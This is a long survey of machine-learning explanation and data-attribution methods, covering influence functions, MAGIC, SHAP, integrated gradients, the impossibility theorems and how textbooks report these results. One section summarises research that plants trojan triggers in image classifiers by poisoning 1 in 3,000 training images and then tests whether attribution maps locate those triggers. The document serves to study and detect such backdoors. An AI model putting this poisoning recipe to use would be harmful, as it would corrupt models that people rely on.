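*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) avoids the Hessian and computes the exact derivative of the test loss with respect to each training example's weight. The method starts from the gradient of the test loss at the model's final parameters and works backwards through every training step, adding up how much each example's weight contributed. The derivative is exact even if training stopped early or the loss is not convex. The method requires fixing the initial parameters and the order of the data, so the result describes one particular model.

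To test the predictions, they removed random subsets of the training data, retrained the model, and compared the predicted and actual test losses. When they removed 1% of the data used to fine-tune Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters, MAGIC's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the actual losses. Predictions from EK-FAC and from TRAK, which compresses gradients by random projection, were no better than guessing. For a small image network, the correlations were 0.96 for MAGIC and 0.25 for existing methods.

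MAGIC becomes less accurate as the share of removed data rises towards 20%, because it still uses a linear approximation. It also needs a training process that responds smoothly to small changes in the data, and many standard training processes do not. Its biggest drawback is that explaining each test example takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) reduce this computation for large sets of test examples by running the backward pass on weighted combinations of them and estimating the individual scores from the results. They tested this on a language model with 92 million parameters, which is very small by current standards.

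An analyst who only wants to find the source of a fact may not need such accuracy. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B on invented facts, so they knew which documents had taught the model each one. As the number of documents per fact rose from 1 to 50, the share of those documents that TRAK found fell from about 0.9 to below 0.1, and EK-FAC's share fell from 0.70 to 0.45. BM25, a standard keyword search that does not use the model, did well throughout.

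Yu and colleagues traced part of the problem to the usual training loss, −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct next word. The gradient of this loss is (1 − p) times the gradient of another loss, the negative log-odds. If a trained model gives a probability of 0.99 to the word that states the fact and 0.5 to an incidental word, the factor is 0.01 for the first word and 0.5, or 50 times as large, for the second. The best-learned words therefore add almost nothing to the score, just as a saturated input barely registers in a plain gradient map.

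Switching to the log-odds gradient and keeping only the highest-scoring words in each document raised the share of correct documents found by 35 to 72 percentage points, depending on the method. Switching to log-odds also helped in a retraining test on a different set of facts. Removing TRAK's highest-ranked documents lowered the retrained model's accuracy by 8% with the old loss and 40% with log-odds. For EK-FAC, both changes together increased the drop from 30% to 46%.

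EK-FAC was useless for Gemma-2B but useful here because the two studies tested it differently. Ilyas and Engstrom removed documents at random, so a good prediction required correct scores for the many documents with small effects. Yu and colleagues removed the top of the ranking, so only that part had to be right. Basu and colleagues had seen the same contrast between high- and low-influence images.

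In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested whether the right training sentences are ranked highest for models trained from scratch. They trained GPT-2-type models with and without the sentences containing a certain grammatical pattern or fact, removing all they could find. For test cases that only the model trained with those sentences got right, they checked what share of the ten highest-scoring training sentences contained the pattern or fact. The best method reached 86% for phrases like "there are few cars". For reflexives, as in "the boy hurt himself", it reached 30%, while keyword search reached 100%. For facts, the figure was at most 35%.

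These numbers may understate how well the methods work. A sentence like "the boy hurt his knee" has no reflexive but could still help a model learn that "boy" goes with "himself". For facts learned from Wikipedia, 66% of the top sentences mentioned only one of the two things the fact connects, such as Paris but not France. Sindlinger and colleagues consider many of these sentences relevant, but the only way to find out whether they influenced the model would be to remove them too and retrain it.

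Other recent work is similarly cautious. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates only weakly matched the effects of reweighting or filtering a language model's training data. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) checks its rankings by retraining the model from scratch without the 20, 50 or 100 highest-ranked samples, but does so for only four generated texts.

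### What a student can take from Molnar's chapter

*Influential Instances* is a good introduction to the question. Starting with deletion makes clear what the formula is meant to estimate, and the advice to check the most influential rows for errors first is sensible. Molnar warns that the approximation can be wrong, but his only evidence on its accuracy is that Koh and Liang found it close to retraining in some examples. The chapter omits work by Basu, Bae, Grosse and their colleagues, all of which came out before the 2025 edition.

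It also leaves out two of the assumptions behind influence functions. In an invented dialogue, a reader learns that influence functions will work if the loss is twice differentiable, and replies, "I trained a neural network with the logistic loss. So, yes." The method also assumes that the loss is convex in the weights and that training reached the minimum, and neural networks usually meet neither assumption.

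Molnar expects deletion diagnostics to work "without problems even with large neural networks in 10 years", because computers keep getting faster. This is unlikely for the largest models, which have grown along with the hardware. Deletion requires retraining the model once per example, and even the sample of text that Sindlinger and colleagues searched had five million sentences. Faster computers also would not remove the noise that Basu and colleagues found on ImageNet, so each deletion would require retraining several times with different seeds.

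Deleting one example at a time can also miss the influence of a group of examples. Suppose 50 documents state a fact and a model can learn it from any ten of them. Deleting any one document changes nothing, so each has zero influence, but deleting all 50 prevents the model from learning the fact. Molnar mentions in one line that researchers can look for influential groups. Attribution for language models should start with groups, because the same information often appears in many training documents.

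*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability for AI safety, introduces the original influence function, reports that it performs poorly in practice, and derives the PBRF version by the same kind of argument. *Steering by Influence* (2026) uses the PBRF version to weight the examples used to build a steering vector. A student who can follow Molnar's formula has most of the mathematics needed for both.

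The student would have to relearn how to interpret the scores. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) points out that the most influential past examples aren't necessarily the best ones to train on next. A high score also doesn't prove that a document caused an output. Someone who suspects that a group of documents did should first check whether a keyword search finds the same ones. If the claim matters, they should remove the whole group, including paraphrases, and retrain the model or a smaller version of it. They should also do a separate retraining run without a random group of the same size, to see how much the output changes by chance.

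## General results against feature attribution, and how textbooks report them

Changing a setting or switching methods may avoid a particular failure of LIME or SHAP, but it does not help against results that apply to whole families of methods. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves the broadest of these, a theorem about every attribution method that is "complete and linear", including SHAP and integrated gradients.

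### The impossibility theorem

Three models with a single feature x show the idea. The baseline is 0 and the input to explain is 1.

| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 1 | Attribution of x | Output at 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f(x) = x | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.1 |
| g(x) = 4x up to 0.4, then 2 − x | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| h(x) = the larger of x and 1 − x | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |

With only one feature, that feature gets the whole difference between the two outputs. Integrated gradients gives the same number for g by averaging its slopes, which gives 4 × 0.4 − 1 × 0.6 = 1. So f and g get the same attribution, although raising x increases one output and lowers the other. h is identical to f near the input, but its attribution is 0.

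For several features, the theorem needs two properties. Completeness, as with integrated gradients, means that the scores add up to the prediction minus the baseline's average output. A method is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of one-feature functions fⱼ, each feature gets the score it would get if its own function were the entire model. For such a model, the two properties together leave only one possible score for feature j, with X drawn from the baseline distribution (which can be a single point):

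φⱼ = fⱼ(xⱼ) − E[fⱼ(Xⱼ)].

This score compares the output at the input with an average over the baseline, and does not use the slope at the input. One can therefore produce any score without changing the model near the input, by changing its outputs farther away until the average reaches the required value.

The theorem has two main conditions. Part of the baseline must lie outside the neighbourhood that the user is asking about, and the set of possible models must be rich enough to combine any local behaviour in question with two linear pieces elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size meet the second condition. Now take any two local behaviours, such as rising and falling, and any rule that chooses between them by looking only at the attribution. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that

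specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

Here specificity is the rule's lowest probability of outputting "rising" across all models that rise, and sensitivity is its lowest probability of outputting "falling" across all models that fall. No rule can beat a coin flip, which scores ½ on both. For example, any rule receives the same value, 1, for models f and g, so if it outputs "rising" for f with probability 0.9, it outputs "falling" for g with probability 0.1.

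These are worst-case probabilities, and a method could still do well on typical models, so Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at averages. Suppose the model is ax² − x with a drawn from a standard normal distribution, the input is 1, and the baseline has a mean of 0 and a mean square of 0.6. The score is 0.4a − 1 and the slope is 2a − 1, so their signs differ when a is between 0.5 and 2.5, which happens 30% of the time. They say the figure for models of this kind is between 25% and 50%, but they omit a condition on the baseline's mean, and with a baseline fixed at 0.84 the signs differ less than 2% of the time.

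They also trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard data sets. For 20 test examples per network, they varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and checked whether the attribution had predicted the effect. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every experiment. On tabular data, the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better. On images, every method was close to guessing, but the test varied single pixels, and people usually read a saliency map by region.

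### What the theorem leaves standing

If a user knows that the model is linear, an attribution of 1 in the example does imply a slope of 1. The plain gradient is not complete, so the theorem does not apply to it, and it distinguishes f (slope 1) from g (slope −1). A complete score is still a correct way to divide the difference between this prediction and the baseline among the features.

For questions about nearby inputs, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend querying the model directly. Suppose an analyst knows that the slope never exceeds 1 and wants to know whether raising x by up to 0.05 can change the output by 0.01. If it can, the output differs from its starting value over at least a fifth of that range, so eleven random queries within the range will detect a change more than 90% of the time. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features changed together,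 and for ten features Bilodeau and colleagues estimate roughly 20,000.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) presents a separate impossibility result for very simple models with one group of correlated features, and proposes scoring groups of features instead. It describes the work of Bilodeau and colleagues as purely negative, which leaves out the option of querying the model.

### When is an explanation informative?

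In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) ask what a user learns from an explanation beyond the prediction. They start from the set of models the user considers possible. The user first rules out every model that would have given a different prediction for the input, then every model that would have received a different explanation. The paper defines an explanation as informative if the second step makes the remaining set less complex.

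Their measure of complexity is how well the best function in a set F can match random labels σᵢ, each +1 or −1, at n random points:

R(F) = E[max over f in F of (1/n) Σᵢ σᵢ f(xᵢ)].

If the model is known to be linear, only one function matches both the prediction and the gradient. One function cannot adapt to the labels, so the complexity drops to 0 and the gradient is informative. If the model could be any differentiable function, the gradient does not reduce the complexity at all. One can take whichever function fits the labels best and bend it in a tiny region around the input to give it the required gradient, without changing its values at the sampled points. For example, x + 0.001 sin(10,000x) stays within 0.001 of the line x, but its slope at 0 is 11.

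Günther and colleagues found the same pattern for other methods, including anchors. An anchor is a rule, such as "area above 50 m² and at least two rooms", under which the model usually predicts the same class.

| Explanation | Not informative if the model could be | Informative if |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Any differentiable function | The gradient's size and rate of change have known limits |
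| SHAP with marginal sampling | A decision tree of any depth | The tree's depth has a known limit |
| Anchor with exceptions | A decision tree of any depth | The tree's depth has a known limit |
| Any counterfactual | A decision tree of any depth, or any continuous function | The tree's depth has a known limit |

An anchor without exceptions and the nearest possible counterfactual are both informative for trees of any depth, because each describes a whole region in which the class stays the same. In practice, however, software usually searches for a nearby input with a different class and does not guarantee that it is the nearest.

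An explanation can be correct but uninformative. In the example, 11 is the correct slope at 0, and Günther and colleagues point out that repeating the prediction as its own explanation would be perfectly faithful. They acknowledge that their definition does not measure how much a user learns.

Their results help to correct Bilodeau and colleagues' claim that, in a small enough neighbourhood, the gradient always shows whether a model is sensitive to a feature. No single neighbourhood size is small enough for every differentiable model, because a model can be flat at the input and rise steeply right beside it. The size needed depends on how sharply the model can bend.

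Günther and colleagues conclude that local explanations in their current form are hardly suitable for audits or for the EU's AI Act, which gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions (Article 86). That conclusion is reasonable if the developer discloses nothing else about the model. But the set of all differentiable functions is far larger than the set of networks that training produces, and some accurate image classifiers are known to have low curvature. A developer who offers a gradient as an explanation should therefore also show how far from the input it holds.

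### When methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method for a prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. The interviewees cared about which features ranked highest, in what order and with which signs. They paid little attention to differences in the raw scores, which they did not consider comparable.

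The researchers turned these answers into measures. Suppose that for a rejected loan, one method's top three features are debt (−), income (+) and age (−), and another's are income (+), debt (+) and postcode (−). Two of the three features match, so feature agreement is 2/3. Neither is in the same position in both lists, so rank agreement is 0. Only income has the same sign in both, so sign agreement is 1/3.

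Krishna and colleagues compared six explanation methods on tabular, text and image data, using enough samples that random variation was not the main cause of disagreement. For a network that sorted news by topic, rank agreement on the top 11 words was mostly below 0.1. On images, LIME and KernelSHAP ranked superpixels similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.90, but the rank correlation between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad on individual pixels was 0.001.

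Some of this disagreement arises because the methods measure different quantities. On tabular data, the plain gradient consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, and integrated gradients agreed with gradient × input, but the two pairs disagreed with each other. The first pair measures slopes, while the second also depends on how far each feature is from its baseline. Suppose a linear model has weights of 3 and 1, and the input equals the baseline in the first feature but is 5 above it in the second. The gradients are 3 and 1 and the integrated gradients are 0 and 5, so the two methods rank the features in opposite orders, even though each is correct about the quantity it measures.

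In a separate online study, the researchers showed 25 people pairs of explanations for the same prediction and asked which they would rely on when the two disagreed. Participants chose KernelSHAP in 66.7% of the disagreements it was part of, and gradient × input in 7%. In about a third of their reasons, they cited a method's theory or how recent it was. In another third, they said one explanation matched their intuition better, which favours plausibility over faithfulness.

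The study's most quoted figure is that 86% of responses showed either an arbitrary rule of thumb for resolving disagreements or no idea how to resolve them. It comes from only 14 people who said they met the problem in their daily work. Seven had a personal rule, five had no method, and two suggested measuring a property such as fidelity. These responses are enough to show that the problem exists, but not how common it is.

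*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that their explanations agree more. That could make reports tidier, but agreement is weak evidence that an interpretation is correct. SHAP and integrated gradients agree perfectly on both f and g, but an analyst who took their shared score of 1 to mean "raise x" would be wrong about g.

### Looking for a planted trigger

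Disagreement is easier to resolve when the right answer is known. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, created such a case by planting trojans, which are hidden rules that make a network give a chosen wrong answer when the input contains a certain trigger. A smiley emoji made the network label almost any photograph "bullfrog", and a strawberry made it label red wolves as geese. To plant these trojans, they pasted the trigger into one in every 3,000 training images and changed the label. The emoji worked 96% of the time and the strawberry 92%.

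They then applied 16 attribution methods to 100 images containing triggers, using two networks, and measured the correlation between each map and the true position of the patch. They also scored an edge detector for comparison, and only occlusion consistently beat it. Five other methods, including the plain gradient, LIME and Shapley value sampling, did modestly better than the edge detector on average, and the remaining ten did not.

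The score is harsh. The patch covers about 8% of the image, and a map that highlighted exactly one quarter of the patch and nothing else would have a correlation of only 0.48, though anyone looking at it would find the trigger. The comparison with the edge detector is more damaging, because the same scoring applied to both.

In another respect the test was too easy, since every image contained the trigger. An engineer looking for an unknown trojan would not have such images, and an attribution map cannot highlight something that is not in the picture. Casper and colleagues therefore also tested methods that generate images to provoke a given output. These methods were better at helping people identify triggers, but still left much room for improvement.

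### The case for imperfect methods

In a newsletter post, *Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?*, Molnar argues that practitioners have to be pragmatic because the need to interpret models keeps coming up. A pragmatist would stop if there were evidence that interpreting a model does more harm than good, but papers showing that a method can mislead in certain scenarios are not enough to rule it out.

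This is a good defence of methods whose results someone later checks. Molnar needed feature importance only to suggest where to look for better data for his water supply forecasts, and the accuracy of the new forecasts showed whether the suggestion was right. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* similarly treats explanations as signals to use alongside other ways of debugging and validating a model. The critics do not rule this out. Bilodeau and colleagues advise users to define their task precisely and then look for a method that solves it, and occlusion passed the test that Casper and colleagues set.

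The defence is much weaker when the explanation is the final product, as when a rejected applicant receives a list of reasons. Nobody checks the list against the model, so errors go unnoticed. "Better than nothing" is also the wrong comparison when one could instead change the feature and look at the new prediction, which takes one query each for f and g.

### From the papers to the teaching material

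LMU Munich's *Limitations of Interpretable Machine Learning Methods* (2020) contains some of the most direct teaching about how these methods fail. It grew out of a student seminar in the summer of 2019 and includes the chapters by Kopper and Gruber on LIME. It covers partial dependence, ALE, permutation importance, LIME and a relative of LOFO. The preface lists four situations in which these methods may not work well: when the model contains interactions, when features are strongly correlated, when the model gets causal relationships wrong, and when the user chooses bad settings. Devoting a whole book to failure, instead of the end of each chapter, was a good idea, but the book predates all the general results above.

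*General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models*, by Molnar and colleagues, organises its warnings by type of mistake instead of by method. It adds warnings about using a method in the wrong context, interpreting models that do not generalise, and ignoring uncertainty. A Munich lecture, *Pitfalls and Best Practices*, condenses the paper into a few slides with examples. In one example, the outcome depends equally on five features, two of which have a correlation of 0.98. The lasso sets the coefficient of one of these two to zero and makes the other's about 1.5 times as large. An explanation that gives the dropped feature no importance could be faithful to this model, even though the outcome depends on that feature in the data.

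A companion lecture, *LIME Pitfalls*, is more specific. It covers unrealistic samples, the choice of neighbourhood, instability and manipulation, and cites the student book on the kernel width. It also includes an example of how a simpler surrogate can match the model less closely. A random forest predicts a probability of 0.143 for one case in a credit data set. A local linear model with three features gives 0.283, almost twice as much, while a more complicated surrogate with all nine features gives 0.148.

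In a box in *Saliency Maps*, in the third edition of his book, Molnar warns against relying on pixel attributions alone and advises readers to "always validate explanations with multiple methods". Most of the data scientists Krishna and colleagues interviewed already did that, and many were left with explanations that disagreed. Advice to validate an explanation against the model, for example by covering the highlighted region, would be more useful.

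The table compares how that chapter and the two lectures cover eight negative results. "In part" means the text describes the result incompletely or with errors.

| Result | *Saliency Maps* | *Pitfalls and Best Practices* | *LIME Pitfalls* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete and linear methods can do no better than guessing: Bilodeau and colleagues | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Methods often disagree, and users lack a way to choose: Krishna and colleagues | Absent | Absent | Absent |
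| Most maps struggle to beat an edge detector at finding triggers: Casper and colleagues | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Some maps barely change when the weights are random: Adebayo and colleagues | In part | Absent | Absent |
| Shifting the data can change a map but not the prediction: Kindermans and colleagues | In part | Absent | Absent |
| Nearly identical inputs can get very different explanations: Ghorbani and colleagues, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola | Reported | Absent | Reported |
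| Developers can hide a model's bias from LIME and SHAP: Slack and colleagues | Absent | Absent | Reported |
| Methods rely on predictions for unrealistic inputs: Molnar and colleagues | Absent | Reported | Reported |

Some of the gaps are reasonable, since a lecture on LIME does not need to cover randomised weights. But all three texts omit the three results that apply to the most methods. *Saliency Maps* is recent enough to include them, since all three papers were out by 2023 and the third edition followed in 2025. The book's reference list includes an impossibility theorem about feature attribution, but this chapter never mentions one. It covers integrated gradients and presents completeness without any warning about its drawbacks.

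The book's organisation probably contributes. It has one chapter per method, so a failure of LIME clearly belongs in the LIME chapter, but a theorem about SHAP and integrated gradients belongs equally to several chapters and can easily be left out of all of them. A general lecture on pitfalls would be the natural place for such a theorem, but the Munich lecture follows a paper first published in 2020.

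### Why a warning may not change practice

A limitation can have little effect on practice even when textbooks report it. In *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, Ragodos, Wang and colleagues (2024) reviewed business research and found a growing trend of using post-hoc explanations to draw conclusions about the data, although the methods exist to explain models. Warnings against this were already available from Molnar and colleagues, who had published theirs four years earlier, and from the Munich lecture, which tells students to decide whether they want to understand the model or the process that generated the data. The researchers may not have read such warnings, but publishing them did not prevent the trend.

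Bilodeau and colleagues cite a similar case, a study of cancer trials which concluded that eligibility criteria with Shapley values near zero had no effect on the hazard ratio, a measure of patients' relative survival. That inference is unsafe in general, because the model h has an attribution of 0 even though its output changes as soon as x does.

One reason may be that readers remember a method's strengths as reasons to trust it. A participant in the study by Krishna and colleagues called integrated gradients more rigorous than SmoothGrad because of "the paper and axioms". One of those axioms, completeness, is also one of the two properties on which the impossibility theorem depends. A student who learns the axiom in the theory section and sees its consequences only in a list of limitations, or not at all, is likely to trust the method more than it deserves.

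A typical chapter presents a method's limitations after the worked application. In Molnar's book, for example, a reader who copies the application has a finished plot before reaching the first warning, and the plot looks the same whether or not the warning applies. The lists of limitations rarely include anything the reader can do about this. "Be careful with correlated features", for instance, does not specify any change to the code.

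Textbook authors could put the check into the worked example instead, by following each attribution plot with a ceteris paribus plot of the highest-scoring feature. The third edition already teaches this plot, and it takes a few more predictions. For the model g, the curve would climb to 1.6 and then fall through the input at 1, so a reader about to recommend raising x would see the mistake.

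## Practitioner handbooks from technical publishers

Checks like that one suit handbooks for working data scientists, because readers tend to run whatever code the book includes. Five such books from O'Reilly, Packt and Manning differ considerably in what they require of readers.

In *An Introduction to Machine Learning Interpretability*, Hall and Gill (2019) mostly ask readers to choose among explanation methods themselves. The booklet has a reference card for each method, covering when to use it, which open-source packages implement it and how complex a model it suits. O'Reilly published it in collaboration with H2O, which sells software for generating explanations, and H2O's package appears on several of the cards.

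The other four books include code for the reader to run. Thampi's *Interpretable AI* (2022) works through the problems of a fictional medical company, such as diagnosing breast cancer. It also teaches network dissection, which matches units of an image network to concepts. Bhattacharya's *Applied Machine Learning Explainability Techniques* (2022) covers nine software frameworks in 306 pages. Munn and Pitman's *Explainable AI for Practitioners* (O'Reilly, 2022) sorts methods by data type, with chapters such as "Explainability for Tabular Data".

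In *Interpretable Machine Learning with Python*, Masís (2023) builds each chapter around a problem. According to Packt's *What this book covers*, the problems include flight delays, defendants' risk of reoffending, and sorting photographs of garbage. Later chapters go beyond explanation and cover how to reduce bias, constrain models, and defend them against attack.

| Book | Intended reader | Main tools | Where it covers failure |
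|---|---|---|---|
| Hall and Gill, August 2019 | Practitioners in business, especially regulated industries | Lists of R and Python packages | Remarks on the cards and about seven pages on limitations |
| Thampi, July 2022 | Data scientists and engineers who know Python | PyTorch and open-source Python libraries | Strengths and weaknesses within the method chapters |
| Bhattacharya, July 2022 | Beginner to intermediate | LIME, SHAP, TCAV, DALEX, DiCE and four others | For SHAP, a list of pros and cons after the tutorial |
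| Munn and Pitman, 2022 | Practitioners putting models into production | TensorFlow, scikit-learn, Google's saliency library | A table of pros and cons before the code |
| Masís, October 2023 | Intermediate to advanced | shap, lime, PyALE, PDPbox, CatBoost | Comparisons between methods |

All five handbooks predate the current generation of language models; the newest is Masís's second edition. Masís and Bhattacharya apply explanation methods to transformers, but Masís's example is a classifier of restaurant reviews.

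### What counts as a good explanation

Hall and Gill apply nearly the same test to every method on their cards: an explanation should increase trust when it agrees with "human domain knowledge and reasonable expectations". A disagreement is worth investigating, as the pneumonia model's handling of asthma showed. But agreement is only evidence that an explanation is plausible, and a plausible explanation may not be faithful to the model.

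Bhattacharya's first criterion for a good explanation is that it agrees with prior beliefs. In *Foundational Concepts of Explainability Techniques*, the opening chapter of Bhattacharya's Packt book, an app predicts that a drive home will take the usual 30 minutes despite rain. The driver doubts this until the app explains that the rain has kept other cars off the road. The driver would find this explanation just as convincing if the model had no data on traffic.

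The chapter's next criterion, fidelity, could have corrected this, but Bhattacharya describes high-fidelity explanations as covering the model's predictions as a whole, and low-fidelity ones as covering a single case or a subset. This confuses how accurately an explanation matches the model with how many cases it covers. A student who learned this definition would distrust local explanations merely because they cover few cases. Yet a ceteris paribus plot covers one case and reproduces the model's predictions exactly, while a global surrogate covers every case and may fit the model badly.

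### What SHAP guarantees, according to each book

Hall and Gill's first advice on explaining individual predictions is "Use Shapley if you can". They call it a slow but exact method with strong theoretical guarantees, and a "Nobel-laureate technique". Lloyd Shapley won the Nobel prize in economics in 2012, but for work on stable matching. On the booklet's card, Hall and Gill describe the contributions as accurate and consistent, but they don't say what the contributions accurately measure. Marginal and conditional sampling give different scores for flat 4, and both sets are exact Shapley values.

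In Manning's *Understanding layers and units*, Thampi describes LIME, SHAP and anchors as all creating a simpler proxy model that behaves similarly to the black box. This overstates what SHAP guarantees. Suppose a model computes x₁ · x₂, the input is (1, 1) and the baseline is (0, 0). Each feature gets a SHAP value of ½. A proxy model that added these values would predict ½ when one feature is present and the other is at its baseline, but the black box returns 0. SHAP guarantees a match only when all the features are present or when none are.

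Bhattacharya promises a "simple, intuitive understanding" of Shapley values in Packt's *Model Interpretability Using SHAP* and concentrates on using the software. That is reasonable for a beginner's book, but it leaves the reader poorly equipped to judge its claims. In Packt's *Advantages and limitations of SHAP*, Bhattacharya lists as one advantage that global SHAP plots extract key information about both the model and the training data. The plots describe the model's output, so if the model has learned something false about the data, they will show it as clearly as they would something true.

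Masís attempts more theory. The first edition introduces the theory in Packt's *Learning about Shapley values* by asking the reader to imagine being blindfolded at a basketball game. A loudspeaker announces when players enter or leave and when the team scores. Over time, the listener works out which players tend to be on court when the team does well. The analogy shows why a player's contribution has to be averaged over many line-ups. It also illustrates the main difficulty with SHAP, because the listener cannot separate the contributions of two players who always play together. Masís next simulates line-ups, which requires someone to decide how the team would have played in combinations that the coach never used.

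That difficulty is a reason to doubt a claim in the first edition's chapter *Global Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods*, which presents SHAP as one of two methods designed to "mostly mitigate" the impact of correlated features. In the earlier example of a copied feature, marginal sampling relies on impossible inputs and conditional sampling gives credit to the copy the model doesn't use, so neither solves the problem.

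### Does SHAP violate the dummy property?

The dummy property is the axiom that a player who adds nothing gets nothing. Molnar writes that Shapley values satisfy it. In a passage comparing SHAP with LIME in the first edition, Masís writes that SHAP values "violate the dummy property". In the second edition, Masís replaces that passage's remark that SHAP values "mean something" with one that they are "supported by theory", but keeps the wording about the dummy property.

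Both authors can be right, because "adds nothing" can mean either that a player in the game adds nothing to any coalition or that a feature has no effect on the model's output.

| How absent features are filled in | A player that adds nothing to any coalition gets 0 | A feature with no effect on the model gets 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed baseline | Always | Always |
| Marginal sampling | Always | Always |
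| Conditional sampling | Always | Not if it is informative about features the model uses |
| Path-dependent TreeSHAP | Always | Guaranteed only if no tree splits on it |

The middle column is Shapley's theorem, which holds for any value function. *The Explanation Game* (2025) also notes that different value functions give different Shapley values, all of which satisfy the axioms. Molnar's statement is therefore true under every sampling method if "nothing" refers to the game. Masís's is true of conditional sampling and path-dependent TreeSHAP if "nothing" refers to the model. The unused copy adds something as a player in the conditional game even though it has no effect on the model.

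Masís's sentence is wrong as a general statement about SHAP, as the surrounding passage shows. There, Masís describes KernelExplainer, the shap package's version of KernelSHAP, as replacing missing values with random ones. This is marginal sampling, which satisfies the dummy property in both senses. Replacing the value of an unused feature never changes the output, so the feature contributes 0 to every coalition. An estimate from a limited number of coalitions may differ slightly from 0, but sampling more coalitions reduces the error.

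The first edition is more careful elsewhere. In the section on summary and dependence plots, Masís (2021) writes that "some explainers don't comply with the dummy property", which is right about the model. But the same sentence calls the use of background data another liberty that SHAP's inventors took. Filling in absent features from background data, independently of the features that are present, guarantees that an unused feature gets 0. The section also repeats the claim that consistency covers substitutability, another name for symmetry. Sundararajan and Najmi's counterexample refutes this claim.

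The sampling choice is easy to miss in the second edition's code. For a model of used-car prices, Masís passes only the trained model to `shap.Explainer` and praises this newer interface for choosing the type of explainer automatically. The package's interventional tree method needs background data. Without any, shap uses the path-dependent method, so Masís's sentence about the dummy property may well be true of the car example. If a reader adds background data as a second argument, that sentence is false of the resulting scores, though the plots look the same.

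*Shapley Values and Additive Explanations*, a chapter of a free online textbook, lists the same four axioms and adds that they are guarantees "for the specified game", so their practical meaning depends on how the analyst defines and estimates the value function.

### Reasons for a refusal

Hall and Gill are most useful on regulated decisions, where they separate three steps that other introductions often merge. Local importance scores measure how much each variable contributed to a decision. Reason codes turn those scores into plain text. An adverse action notice matches the reasons to the legal grounds on which a lender or employer may refuse someone. Hall and Gill also remind readers that a system that affects people will make wrong decisions, and that those people need an explanation to appeal.

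They suggest ranking Shapley values to produce the reason codes, and think the method's long-standing theory may make it more suitable for regulated industries. But the theory does not determine which reason ranks first. Suppose a lender's model computes 2 × income − 3 × debt and rejects an applicant with an income of 30 and a debt of 20, both in thousands.

| Background data | Average income | Average debt | Score for income | Score for debt |
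|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 40 | 15 | −20 | −15 |
| Approved applicants | 42 | 10 | −24 | −30 |

The main reason for the refusal is low income in one letter and high debt in the other. Both sets of scores satisfy all of Shapley's axioms, and the model is simple enough to read. A lender could choose the background data that gave the more convenient reason.

Pliatsika, in *We need to explain our explanations*, argues that explanations should come with a formal definition of the context in which people will use them and a disclosure of the technical assumptions. For the rejected applicant, this would at least mean stating the comparison group. Regulators are still discussing these issues. In February 2026, Sheh, in *Shapley Values and the Reason for Explanation*, showed a book club of US insurance regulators ways to interpret SHAP and some alternatives to it.

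Hall and Gill's best suggestion is to combine Shapley values with a model that people can read. They show a single decision tree for credit default, highlight one borrower's path through it, and put that borrower's Shapley values alongside so that readers can check the values against the path. Hall and Gill also recommend more interpretable models for high-stakes uses in general, as does Bhattacharya, who would accept some loss of accuracy to get them.

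Their example of an appeal, however, needs something other than attribution. In 2016, Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner in New York State, could not make a direct case against a mistaken recommendation from a proprietary model. With a ranked list of contributions, he might have known where to look. But to show that an error in his record had affected the recommendation, he would have needed someone to correct the error and run the model again.

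### What the code teaches

The realistic data sets are an advantage over toy examples. Before explaining the model of car prices, Masís measures its accuracy on 64,000 test cars and finds that it explains 94% of the variance, with a typical error of nearly $3,100 and some extremely large errors. This check guards against explaining a model that does not generalise, a pitfall that Molnar and colleagues describe.

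Hall and Gill teach a similar habit using simulated data with known interactions. They combine a surrogate tree, a partial dependence plot and ICE curves to find the interactions, and add a histogram to show where the data are too sparse to trust the partial dependence curve. This combination is close to the safe default for partial dependence.

The explanations around the code are less reliable. Masís describes interactions as what a model may do with correlated features, but the model x₁ · x₂ has a strong interaction even if the features are independent, and x₁ + x₂ has none even if they are identical. Hall and Gill recommend ALE plots for data with strong correlations or interactions, but the ALE curve for x₁ · x₂ can be flat.

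Munn and Pitman come closest to including the checks in the worked example. Their O'Reilly chapter *Explainability for Image Data* warns that integrated gradients can be sensitive to the baseline before presenting any code, then demonstrates this with a photograph of a white cockatoo. As the baseline fades into the photograph, the network becomes confident after about 15% of the transition from black, about 25% from white and about 90% from random noise. The final maps from the black and white baselines are quite different. The chapter also suggests baselines suited to the task, such as a photograph of the empty assembly line for a model that inspects products.

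The notebook includes a function that tests whether the attributions add up to the change in the predicted probability. If the gap is more than 0.05, Munn and Pitman advise using more steps. This is better than a warning because it gives the reader a number to act on. But the threshold is absolute, so if the probability rises by only 0.04, attributions of zero for every pixel would pass.

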